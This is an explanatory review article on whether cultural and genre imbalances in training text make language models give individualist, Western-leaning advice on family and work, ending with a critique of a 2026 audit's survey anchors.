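# How cultural and genre imbalances in training text affect language models' advice on family, work and land

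## How an imbalance in training text could become advice

Large language models are programs that write by predicting, one small piece at a time, what text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Developers train the models on enormous collections of writing that represent the world unevenly. English far outweighs Indonesian or Hausa, and self-help columns and management articles are much easier to find online than a record of how one family dealt with a problem with a relative. People now ask these chatbots for advice about family quarrels, business plans, meetings and land, and researchers have begun to ask whether the imbalances in the text carry over into the advice.

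In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin (2026) describes how a friend in Indonesia asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. ChatGPT replied in faultless Indonesian, advising the friend to put their own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect the friend's boundaries. Barkin, who has studied Indonesia for more than thirty years, saw this as American advice in Indonesian words, given in a society where consensus and family harmony tend to matter more.

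Barkin's story is only an anecdote. Barkin gives no transcript, model version or details of the dispute, and does not report asking the question in English for comparison. For some disputes, cutting a relative off is sound advice anywhere. But the story is specific enough to ask what would have to happen inside a model to produce such a reply.

### From a pile of text to an answer

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, or collection of training text. It learns, for example, how an advice columnist is likely to answer a letter about an overbearing mother-in-law. Marks, Lindsey and Olah compare the pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, because predicting a forum thread or a speech requires some representation of the person behind it (*The Persona Selection Model*, 2026,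 on the research blog of Claude's developer, Anthropic).

In post-training, which comes next, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant so that the assistant's replies become more helpful, accurate and thoughtful by the developer's standards. Almost everyone who asks a chatbot for advice is using a post-trained model.

Genre, which linguists often call "register", means a kind of writing with its own purpose and habits, such as a how-to guide, a sermon or a forum post. A default answer is what the model produces when the prompt (the text the user types) names no country or culture. The Indonesian friend may have received something close to a default answer, since the language of the question was the only certain clue to the friend's society.

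### The mixture explanation

The usual account of how training text shapes a model's answer treats the answer as a mixture. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave an early mathematical version of this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, though they were studying how a model picks up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, not culture. They assumed that each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how it unfolds. A short biography, for instance, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation. To predict well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Its output is then an average over all concepts, weighted by how probable each is given the prompt.

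Put "kind of source text" in place of "concept", and the chance of a given piece of advice becomes:

P(advice | prompt) = sum over kinds of text of [ weight of that kind, given the prompt × how often that kind gives the advice ]

Suppose a corpus holds two kinds of text about family conflict, and writers advise "set a boundary" 80% of the time in the first kind and 20% of the time in the second. If a prompt leads the model to give the first kind 90% of the weight and the second 10%, the chance of the boundary advice is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If another prompt leads it to weight them equally, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

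The weights come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Each kind's weight is proportional to its share of the corpus multiplied by how likely the prompt's wording is in text of that kind. Suppose the two kinds make up 90% and 10% of the relevant text. If a bare question about a quarrel is equally likely in both, the weights match those shares. If the user also mentions a grandmother in the house and an elder whom everyone must consult, and such details are nine times as common in the second kind, the two weights become equal (0.9 × 1 against 0.1 × 9). The rarer kind of text can therefore still prevail, but only if the user supplies the evidence for it, and users who take their surroundings for granted have little reason to mention them.

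A lopsided corpus could also yield advice that is more uniform than the corpus itself. If a system always returns its most probable answer, advice with a 74% probability will appear every time. Post-training pushes models toward this uniformity, since developers usually want similar replies to the same prompt.

With the invented numbers, no rewording of the prompt can push the boundary advice below 20% or above 80%, because an average cannot leave the range of the values averaged. A kind of text that is absent from the training data also gets zero weight, however strongly the prompt points to it. Xie and colleagues tested something like this with small models. They trained the models on about 10 million tokens (word-like pieces) of artificial text generated from five concepts, then gave one model prompts built from five other concepts that were absent from that text. The model failed to learn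 from those prompts.

That conclusion should be applied with care outside the laboratory. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might cope with unseen combinations of familiar parts. A user can also supply the missing norms in the prompt. And for a language with as many speakers as Indonesian, total absence from the training text is seldom the likely problem. Barkin's small tests also suggest this. When Barkin asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to define *malu*, an Indonesian word often translated as "shame", the answers acknowledged its social side, the awareness of one's place among others. When a scenario merely used the word, all three systems treated it as a private emotion to manage through self-reflection and confidence. The systems may draw on reference works and ethnography when asked for a definition, but on self-help when given a personal problem. This explanation is conjecture,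 since Barkin's article gives no counts of answers.

*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, by Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), offers a possible reason why a question in Indonesian did not shift the weights by itself. They found that models first work out a task in a way largely independent of the output language, then translate the answer. If advice follows the same path, its content could be settled before the Indonesian wording has much effect. They were studying poor text quality in languages with less training data, so applying their finding to advice is an inference. *Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, tests defaults more directly, using 2,156 questions in 12 languages whose correct answers depend on the place, with no place named. These questions concern laws, dates and measurements, which have right answers in each country, unlike advice about an uncle.

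### What post-training does to the mixture

The formula describes a model's output, and nobody has found its weights stored as separate, labelled quantities inside the model. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, a 2025 paper on confirmation bias, applies the same kind of mixture to prompt wording and warns that a small change of phrasing reweights several hidden concepts at once. Adding "I live in Indonesia" to a question may therefore alter the model's assumptions about income, religion and schooling as well as family duty.

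Post-training is a bigger complication. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, treat the mixture as one of speakers, each with their own beliefs, feelings and goals. They argue that a pretrained model approximates this mixture well if the corpus is representative, which is in doubt here. They say the personality behind the replies hardly depends on the context after post-training, because the developer has trained in a single voice. They compared seven pairs of models, before and after post-training, on five collections of conversation. The models predicted human replies about as well as their own before post-training, but predicted their own far better afterwards. The arithmetic above therefore fits a pretrained model better than the post-trained chatbot people use.

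Marks and colleagues think that post-training forms the assistant by selecting and refining one of the many characters that pretraining made available, though they are unsure how complete this account is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out a related hypothesis, that the assistant is pieced together from fragments of many speakers in the corpus and inherits whatever values those fragments carry. If so, a skew in the corpus would remain after post-training.

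Studies of models' internal activity offer some evidence that traits formed in pretraining can last through post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines directions in that activity that correspond to character traits and that researchers can use to strengthen or weaken them. In OLMo-3, an open model, these directions were already present after 0.22% of pretraining and remained largely effective for steering the finished chatbots. Post-training changed how strongly the traits showed but did not erase them. The study covered four traits, none of which were cultural values.

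### Whose life, and what kind of writing

Training text can be imbalanced in whose lives it describes (cultural skew) and in what kinds of writing describe them (genre skew). Genre matters even within one culture. An American farming family's letters may be full of duty, patience and compromise, while a self-help book on their shelf recommends setting boundaries. An Indonesian household also looks different in a sermon than in a magazine column about difficult relatives.

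Cultural and genre imbalances overlap because societies differ in what they write down. When elders settle a dispute by talking, hardly any text records how they did it, while societies where people pay counsellors and buy advice books produce a great deal of text about handling conflict. A corpus can therefore contain plenty of text in a society's language but little about how that society handles conflict. If a developer added a million Indonesian pages, most of them translated wellness and business articles, the corpus would contain more Indonesian, but the model's advice might not change.

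### How researchers measure cultural difference

Researchers need a measure of what people in different societies value before they can call advice skewed. The most common is the scale from individualism to collectivism, which the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede introduced in 1980. At the individualist end, ties are loose and people look after themselves and their immediate family. At the collectivist end, people belong from birth to strong groups, often extended families, that protect them in exchange for loyalty. Cutting off a relative ends that exchange, so family questions are especially useful for testing whether a model's advice favors individualism.

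Individualism is one of six dimensions in Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture*. Another is power distance, the extent to which people with less power accept that others have more, which affects who speaks up in a meeting. The other four concern gender roles, anxiety about the unknown, orientation to the future and indulgence.

The original country scores come mainly from surveys of IBM employees in 1967 and 1973. Komisarof and Akaliyski, in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism*, list the standard criticisms: old data, unrepresentative respondents, and questions that barely relate to the idea they are meant to measure. For example, wanting good physical working conditions counted as collectivist. In 2023 the consultancy associated with the framework replaced the individualism scores with newer ones, in which Japan scores 62 and the United States 60. The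 old and new scores correlate at 0.75, so they broadly agree, but a study that treats Japan and the United States as opposites depends heavily on which set its designers picked.

Much of the research on language models instead uses the World Values Survey, which is repeated internationally with nationally representative samples. Wave 7 ran from 2017 to 2022 and reached 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. The next wave began in January 2024. The survey records what people tell an interviewer about their values. Averages of those answers don't show what the same people would advise a friend who is owed money by a brother.

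An old objection to all these measures is that a national average hides the variation within a country. Hofstede accepted this, describing the country maps as rough "climate maps" and insisting that the dimensions describe societies, not individuals. A software engineer in Jakarta and a rice farmer in Central Java may want quite different outcomes from the same quarrel, so a chatbot that gave every Indonesian user the collectivist answer would be replacing one stereotype with another.

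Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, criticised psychologists for drawing conclusions about humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In leading journals from 2003 to 2007, 96% of research subjects came from Western industrialised countries with 12% of the world's population. Henrich and colleagues show that such subjects are often outliers. This matters for models' advice because training text includes psychological research and popular writing based on it, so a single genre can bring a cultural skew with it.

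Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agreed that the recruitment was lopsided but suggested another explanation for the differences. In economic games, where subjects divide real money with strangers, people in different places may play differently because they understand the situation differently, without any deep difference in psychology. Similarly, if two chatbots give different advice on a family dilemma, their answers may be based on different assumed facts about the family.

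### Three links in the proof

To show that an imbalance in training text shapes a model's advice, researchers have to establish that the text is skewed, that the advice is skewed, and that the first causes the second. They can measure skew in the text by counting, if developers disclose enough of it. English made up nearly nine tenths of the text used to train Meta's Llama 2, but the makers of the main commercial models publish no such breakdown. To measure skew in the advice, researchers need many answers to controlled questions, rather than a single conversation, and a defensible standard for judging them.

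Barkin's story has more than one possible explanation. The model may have learned to recommend boundary-setting from its training text. Or the people who rated its replies during post-training may have preferred assertive advice, in which case a model trained on perfectly balanced text could have given the same answer. Finding that both the text and the advice are skewed is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

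An experiment can isolate the effect of training text by changing the text and keeping everything else the same. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) did this for genre in *Register Always Matters*. They trained small models of identical design, with 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), mostly on a single genre of English web text each, and gave them the same tests. The model trained on how-to guides was good at physical reasoning but barely better than guessing on world knowledge. Narrative text helped with questions about social situations. So genre alone can change what a model does. However, the tests were multiple-choice, and the models had no post-training. An equivalent experiment on advice would have to vary the culture or genre of the training text, give every model the same post-training, and then ask each one about the uncle.

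## What the training text contains and what it has been shown to cause

The main commercial developers keep their training text private, but some developers of open models release theirs, and many teams train on the same public datasets. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues labelled 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets in *The Culture Funnel* (2026) to see how much of the material concerns culture, and which cultures it concerns.

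### Counting culture in the training data

The team used a language model, Cohere's Command-A, as the labeller. It gave each sample a tag for cultural content, a subject, a task and, where local customs mattered, a country. Under the team's instructions, a request to write a formal email to a boss in Korea counts as cultural, because workplace manners depend on the country. "Tell me about Mount Everest" does not. These are the results for four widely used training datasets:

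| Dataset | Stage of training | Samples tagged | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining (web pages) | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Post-training (instructions to follow) | 1.51 million | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Post-training (prompts with rated replies) | 62,000 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Post-training (reasoning problems) | 110,000 | 0.8% |

Sahu and colleagues call this a funnel because the cultural share shrinks between the web text and the later stages. But the share is higher in UltraFeedback, the kind of data developers use after the instruction examples, than in Dolci. The difference comes from mathematics, which makes up 42% of the tagged Dolci samples and 4% of UltraFeedback. Without mathematics, the cultural share is 18% to 19% in both datasets.

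A bigger problem with the comparison to web text is that the team tagged whole documents from CulturaX but only users' prompts from the later datasets, and a long page has more chances than a short question to mention a festival or a currency. By a rough estimate from the team's breakdown by subject, about 26% of Dolci would count as cultural, instead of 12%, if it had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own cultural share within each one. The turn to technical subjects therefore explains only part of the drop from 65%. The difference in tagging could explain some of the rest, but probably not all of it, because 68% of the prompts in Aya, which a multilingual community wrote, got a cultural tag. The team also left out Dolci's code and tool-use data, so the dataset's true cultural share is probably below 12%.

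The country tags give a rough idea of whose culture the web text describes. Among English pages with a cultural tag and an identifiable country, the United States accounts for 18%, India for 8%, and the United Kingdom and Australia for about 4% each. These shares may understate the imbalance, because the labeller assigned a country only when the text depended on local customs. An American column about difficult relatives that never mentions America would get no country tag, though such columns are the text most likely to shape advice about relatives.

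These figures also don't reflect English's share of actual training text. The team took 100,000 English documents and about 10,000 in each other language, so English makes up roughly 12% of the CulturaX sample, compared with nearly nine tenths of Llama 2's training text. India was the most frequently named country in the whole sample, probably because several Indian languages each got the same quota as far larger ones. The even sampling does help show what happens as a corpus takes in more languages. When Sahu and colleagues added languages one at a time, the number of countries kept rising but the share of cultural content levelled off.

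Of about 306,000 requests for general advice, 19% had cultural tags. This share reflects what people ask chatbots at least as much as what developers train models on, because about 2.9 million of the pool's 4.6 million rows came from ShareLM, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. In every dataset, most cultural tags marked facts, traditions and passing references such as place names. A sample can be tagged because it mentions a dish, even if it contains nothing about how a family settles a quarrel.

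To check the model's tags, three people labelled each of 100 Aya prompts in several languages. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In English text, the model agreed almost completely with the majority of people on countries (0.94), but much less on cultural content (0.27). The people agreed with one another only slightly more on cultural content (0.32), so much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as culture. The country figures therefore look reliable, but the cultural shares are rough. Nobody checked the tags on web pages by hand.

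Even perfect tagging would miss assumptions that writers leave unstated. "How do I stop my mother-in-law visiting every day?" names no country or custom, so it would probably get no cultural tag. Any answer still implies a position on what relatives owe each other. Counting explicit references cannot show whether the four fifths of advice requests without a cultural tag are neutral or full of one society's habits that writers there have no need to mention.

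### Which kinds of writing fill the web

Genre is easier to count. For the single-genre experiment, Myntti and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the English part of HPLT v2, a public web collection. For each main genre, the table gives the amount of text they found, in billions of tokens, and the average score, on nine standard tests, of the model they trained on that text.

| Genre | Text available (billion tokens) | Average test score |
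|---|---|---|
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 416 | 44.7% |
| How-to guides and recipes | 100 | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news, blogs) | 545 | 44.1% |
| Wikis and information sites | 695 | 43.7% |
| Discussion forums | 314 | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 32 | 42.2% |
| Advertising and commercial sites | 421 | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated text | 306 | 37.4% |
| Lyrics and poems | 20 | 35.8% |

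Commercial text outweighs interviews and speeches by 13 to 1. This imbalance matters for advice because people conduct most family quarrels and most meetings out loud. But the categories are so broad that a management article could fall under opinion, how-to or commercial text, and Myntti and colleagues don't count self-help or management writing separately. Barkin and others suspect that self-help and management writing dominate the training text about personal and working life, which is plausible, but these counts can't confirm it.

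The scores are good causal evidence because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens and only the text differed. A model trained on the ordinary mixture scored 45.7%, higher than a model trained on any single genre in the table. The model trained on a blend of instructions, descriptions and opinion scored highest, at 47.5%, and the one trained on the same blend without opinion scored 46.6%. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so gaps of a point or less may be chance, but the nine-point gap between how-to guides and lyrics is less likely to be.

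None of these results measure advice. A model that can identify why a friend is upset might still recommend confronting the friend, apologising or asking an aunt to mediate, and nobody asked these models which they would recommend. The measured gains were also small. Even on the test about social situations, where narrative text helped, the narrative model improved by only about three percentage points over its whole training.

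### Tracing a model's words to documents

Retraining a model for every question is expensive. Researchers can instead take a finished model whose corpus is public and trace what it writes back to that corpus. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) does this for food and clothing with a method called MEMOed. It uses OLMo-7B, an open model whose training corpus, Dolma, is searchable.

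1. The researchers give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and collect 300 completions for each of 110 cultures. They do the same for clothing.
2. A second language model picks out the foods and garments in the completions. The researchers call these "symbols".
3. For each pairing of a culture and a symbol, they search the corpus for documents that mention both, and count how often each document names the culture and how often it names any other. A document counts as evidence for the pairing if it names the culture at least as often as all others combined, and if culture and symbol lie close enough together for the model to have read them in one stretch (2,048 tokens). If the culture has between half as many mentions as the others and an equal number, the two must lie within two sentences of each other.
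4. They divide the number of these documents by the number of all documents that contain the symbol. The result is the pairing's contribution score.
5. They compare the scores of all the cultures for which the model produced that symbol. If one culture's score stands at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, they class the symbol as memorised for that culture. For symbols that the model produced for only a handful of cultures, they take the highest score, provided it passes a minimum.

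Biryani, for example, passes the test for India, while roast turkey shows no such peak. By this standard the model had memorised 46% of the 2,370 different foods it named and 26% of the 1,002 garments. Those percentages count each food or garment once, however often the model wrote it. Counted by response, memorised foods made up only 4.1% of the answers about food, and memorised garments 0.8% of those about clothing. Generic items such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts, which the model offered for more than half of all cultures, made up 79% of the food responses and 91% of the clothing responses.

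Cultures mentioned in more of the corpus's documents tended to have more memorised symbols, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing (1 would be a perfect match). For Mexico, 42% of food responses contained something memorised, compared with none for Trinidad. The model also used symbols from well-documented cultures when writing about others, for instance by describing Koreans in kimonos. Nearly all the generic garments appeared at least a thousand times more often in the corpus than the memorised ones.

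This is the closest link between a corpus and a model's cultural output in any of these studies, but it is a correlation, because Li and colleagues did not retrain the model with documents added or removed. Part of the correlation may also come from the method, since a culture with few documents has fewer chances to pass the test in step 5. They checked the classification by asking 257 participants born in eight countries which items were typical of their own culture, and the answers matched it reasonably well.

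If advice works like clothing, the greater danger is that a model gives everyone the same generic advice, the equivalent of jeans and a shirt, rather than giving Indonesians distinctively American advice. It might tell everyone to communicate openly, set a boundary and look after themselves. This is speculation, and MEMOed would be hard to adapt to test it, because advice is harder to search for than a word like "kimono". A recommendation to let an elder brother speak first can be worded in many ways, and many documents that teach it never state it.

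A more general tool has the same limitation. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds, within seconds, passages in the training data that match parts of an OLMo model's answer word for word. Its developers demonstrate it on facts, seemingly creative phrases and mathematics. A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. No published study appears to have used this or any other method to trace a model's advice on family, work or land to particular documents.

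### When a common word is harder for the model

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) found that in Arabic, models' performance does not improve steadily as a culture's foods, names and places appear more often in the training text, so scarcity is not the whole problem. Their test set, CAMeL-2, has 58,086 names of people, places, foods and other things from Arab and Western culture, in both Arabic and English. They placed the names in real social media posts and asked models to pick them out.

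In Arabic posts, Meta's Llama 3.3 found 96% of the Western place names but only 81% of the Arab ones. In English translations of the same posts, it found 99.9% of the Western names and 98.6% of the Arab ones. The model could therefore recognize Arab place names, but did so less reliably in Arabic than in English.

Naous and Xu then compared accuracy with how often each name occurs in mC4, a large web corpus they used as a stand-in because the models' real training data is secret. Models did best on names that occur between a thousand and a hundred thousand times. They did poorly on some very rare names, as expected, but accuracy also fell for names that occur more than a million times. Many of those names are also ordinary Arabic words. *Makloube*, for instance, is a rice dish but also means "flipped". On frequent place names with a second meaning, even the largest models barely reached 70%,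 against about 90% for frequent names without one. Western names seldom have this problem in Arabic, because writers spell them by sound and the result usually has no other meaning.

The way models divide text into tokens adds to the difficulty. A very common word becomes a single token, which is the same whether the word means the dish or the adjective. Models did worst on Arab place names of this kind. Models with the largest Arabic vocabularies, which turn more words into single tokens, did worse than those with medium-sized ones. Words that Arabic shares with Persian, Urdu and other languages in the same script caused similar errors.

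The study counted strings of letters, and most of the million occurrences of a word like "flipped" have nothing to do with food, so the results don't show that more writing about Arab food makes models worse at handling it. They do undermine the use of word counts in a corpus to measure how well a model can know a culture. The study also tested only whether models could find a name in a post. Whether double meanings affect advice is untested, although Barkin's experience with *malu* suggests that a model can define a word correctly and still misapply it.

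### Post-training as a rival cause

All of this concerns pretraining text. Post-training can also tilt advice, through raters' preferences or written principles. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a constitution, and published the latest version in January 2026. A principle of respecting each user's own choices could make a model's family advice more individualistic.

A Western lean in a finished model is weak evidence about what caused it. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated an experiment in which Yan Tao and colleagues had attributed GPT models' Western lean to training data. They gave ten questions from international values surveys to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Every model they could place on a map of world cultures fell in the half that stands for self-expression, including four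 made in China. Those four may share English web text or post-training data with the American models, or the method may push every model the same way. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries on the map. For 42% of model-question pairs, this kind of noise was larger than the differences between models. AceGPT, the only model in the group aimed at Arabic speakers, refused too many questions to be placed on the map, so the study can't show whether Arabic training shifted its values.

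Comparing a model before and after post-training is a better way to locate the cause. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven open models, using invented disputes between countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the model has to say which side was more justified. Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. Afterwards, six of the seven had shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country, with Western models turning against China and most Chinese models toward it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to odds of 18 to 1 in China's favour.

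The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Chance alone could produce a result of six out of seven (p = 0.125 on a simple count), and only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the pretrained models may have preferences that their test did not bring out. The contrast between humans and data is also partly a matter of wording, because raters' judgements reach a model as training data too.

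Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled that data directly. They took American opinion survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They then built eleven training sets, in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and used them to post-train three pretrained models. On questions the training covered, the models' answers favoured the larger group by more than the training set did. This exaggeration also appeared in the full spread of probabilities, so it did not come only from always giving the most likely answer. On questions the training did not cover, the models moved in the same direction, but less. When they reasoned before answering, the exaggeration mostly disappeared and the balance of their answers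 roughly matched the data.

Whether balanced data undid the lean depended on the training method. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, brought even the most partisan models back to the middle. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, moved them little unless the new data favoured the opposite side. These results cover only multiple-choice opinions from one country, but they clearly show that an imbalance in post-training data can by itself create a lean larger than the one in the data.

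*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested something closer to advice. Models were given situations in which a person's own preference conflicts with a local custom, such as a guest at an Indian dinner who is expected to wait for the host but would rather eat while the food is hot. The model had to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. Post-training moved Llama strongly and Qwen slightly toward personal preference, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward custom. After post-training, Llama allowed the preference about a third of the time, and Mistral almost never did.

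Borah and colleagues suggest that Llama's training for helpfulness may have taught it to treat a stated preference as a legitimate goal, though developers' published descriptions don't give enough detail to test this. The models in this comparison were small, with eight billion parameters or fewer, and the prompt told them what the custom was, which someone asking a chatbot about an uncle usually wouldn't do. Still, the difference between models counts against the idea that post-training makes every model more individualist.

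Evidence on the other side comes from post-training itself. Developers often turn raters' choices into a reward model, a program that scores possible replies so that training can favour the higher-scoring ones. They usually build it from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and checked how each scored every word in its vocabulary. Those built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In one case the same developer had used the same human preferences for both, but the top answers were still "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

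Christian and colleagues found the same split in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. This suggests that training on raters' preferences does not simply overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. It does not show that the pretraining text caused the split, because Llama and Gemma also differ in design and training methods, and nobody has traced the split to particular documents. The difference is also one of degree, since even the Llama-based models had more relationship words than words about individual goals in their top ten.

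No study found so far gives a model the same open-ended request for advice before and after post-training. Audits such as *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), which gave personal dilemmas to three commercial systems, can test only finished chatbots. The comparison would be fairly easy with open models. A pretrained model doesn't answer questions reliably, but it will continue a document. A researcher could give it a letter to an advice columnist, collect a few hundred of the replies it writes, and then give the same letter to the chatbot built from that model.

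## Family dilemmas put to three models in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an audit published in 2026 by the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, is the most direct test of Barkin's suspicion. Jeripity Venkata put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading commercial models early that year, as if the users came from ten different countries.

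In one dilemma, an eldest child whose ageing parents need regular support has a career opportunity abroad. The parents insist they will be fine but are visibly struggling, the younger siblings can't manage alone, and the extended family calls staying a duty. In another, the user's family has found an educated, financially stable person from a respected family for the user to marry. The user feels no emotional connection, but the family says feelings grow after commitment and has already begun making plans. The other eight concern a degree the user's parents chose, a husband who wants his wife to give up her career, an unhappy marriage with young children, therapy that the family considers shameful, a religious event that clashes with a professional one, a dismissive doctor, a manager's bad decision, and a relative who is harming people outside the family.

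For nine of the countries, each model answered three versions of every dilemma: one in the country's own language with no country named, one in that language with a sentence such as "I am from India" added, and one in English with the same sentence. For the United States, each model answered only an English version that named no country. The models gave 840 answers in total. Jeripity Venkata counts seven languages, but the paper lists nine.

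Two other language models then scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced, and Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores. To judge whether an answer suited the user's country, Jeripity Venkata subtracted from this average an "anchor", a figure from 1 to 5 calculated from World Values Survey answers in that country. The result, the survey gap, is positive when the advice is more individualist than the anchor. The anchors contain a serious mistake, so the scores in the first three columns below are more informative than the gaps in the last.

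| Country | Own language, no country named | Own language, country named | English, country named | Average anchor | Survey gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (English throughout) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
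| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | 3.51 | +0.68 |
| United States | 4.23 | – | – | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The gaps for Nigeria, India, Germany and Japan are the ones Jeripity Venkata reports. The others follow from the paper's tables by subtraction.

### What the scores show

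When the prompt named no country, the answers were fairly individualist in eight of the nine languages, scoring between 3.90 and 4.23. Asking in Korean or Russian hardly changed the score, but answers in Hindi were nearly balanced, at 3.15.

Naming the country often had a larger effect. The score fell by 0.4 for Nigeria, where the sentence naming the country was the only change, and by about half a point for Mexico and China. It barely moved for Russia and rose slightly for Germany and Brazil. The models can apparently adjust their advice toward what a Mexican or Nigerian family might expect, but do so only when the user says where they are from.

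Scores also varied widely by type of dilemma. Jeripity Venkata reports these results as survey gaps, and adding the anchors back gives the scores. Answers averaged about 4.3 on the wife's career, 4.2 on arranged marriage, 3.9 on the unhappy marriage, 3.2 on the clash between a religious event and a career opportunity, and 3.1 on the manager's bad decision.

Jeripity Venkata emphasizes the manager dilemma, the only one with a clearly negative survey gap (−0.26). The models seemed more deferential at work than the survey implied, while they pushed autonomy at home. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned this caution from HR guides and management forums, but did not test the idea. A simpler explanation is that the dilemma describes a workplace where open objections count as disrespect and could seriously damage the user's career, so caution would be sensible advice almost anywhere.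 A score of 3.1 is also balanced rather than deferential. The difference from the marriage dilemmas is real, but a single dilemma can't establish how models advise people at work.

GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Claude, and Gemini averaged a little under half a point lower than both. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude's constitution may explain its high score, but OpenAI trains GPT-5.4 without that document.

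### The survey comparison

The main result is an average survey gap of +0.76. Jeripity Venkata interprets this as the models pushing Western values on everyone else, most strongly where the cultural distance is greatest, and names Nigeria and India. The paper's tables don't fit that interpretation very well. Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. If the models were exporting American values, their advice should suit Americans, but the gap is +0.65 for the United States and +0.68 for Germany, not far below India's +0.82. Taken at face value, these figures suggest a general tilt toward personal autonomy at least as much as an export of American values.

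But the figures can't be taken at face value, because most of the anchors come from the wrong survey questions. Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to one of five questions. This is how the labels in the paper compare with the official World Values Survey questionnaire for Wave 7:

| Question | Label in the audit | What interviewers asked about | Dilemmas it anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Parents' choice of degree, manager, doctor |
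| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | Wife's career |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Eldest child abroad, harmful relative |
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion | Therapy, religious event |

Only the religion question matches its label. IHSN's catalogues of the survey data confirm two of the mismatches. *World Values Survey* (2023), on the Canadian data, lists Q71 as confidence in the government, and *World Values Survey* (2024), on the American data, lists Q45 as greater respect for authority.

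The anchors make it unlikely that Jeripity Venkata used the right data and only printed the wrong question numbers. On the supposed divorce question, Germany (2.35) and the United States (2.10) rank as slightly more collectivist than India (2.39), which would be a very odd result for attitudes to divorce. On the supposed authority question, China is at the deferential extreme, and Mexico and Brazil are at or near the other. That ranking makes little sense for willingness to challenge a boss, but it is plausible for trust in government, which Chinese respondents regularly report at very high levels.

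The paper's check on the anchors could not have caught the error. Jeripity Venkata asked another model, GPT-4o, to match the dilemmas to the same five topics, and it chose the same topic for seven of the ten. This tests whether "divorce" is a sensible topic for an unhappy marriage, but not whether Q45 is about divorce.

The anchors also have a problem of scale. Jeripity Venkata converted each country's average answer, x, with the formula

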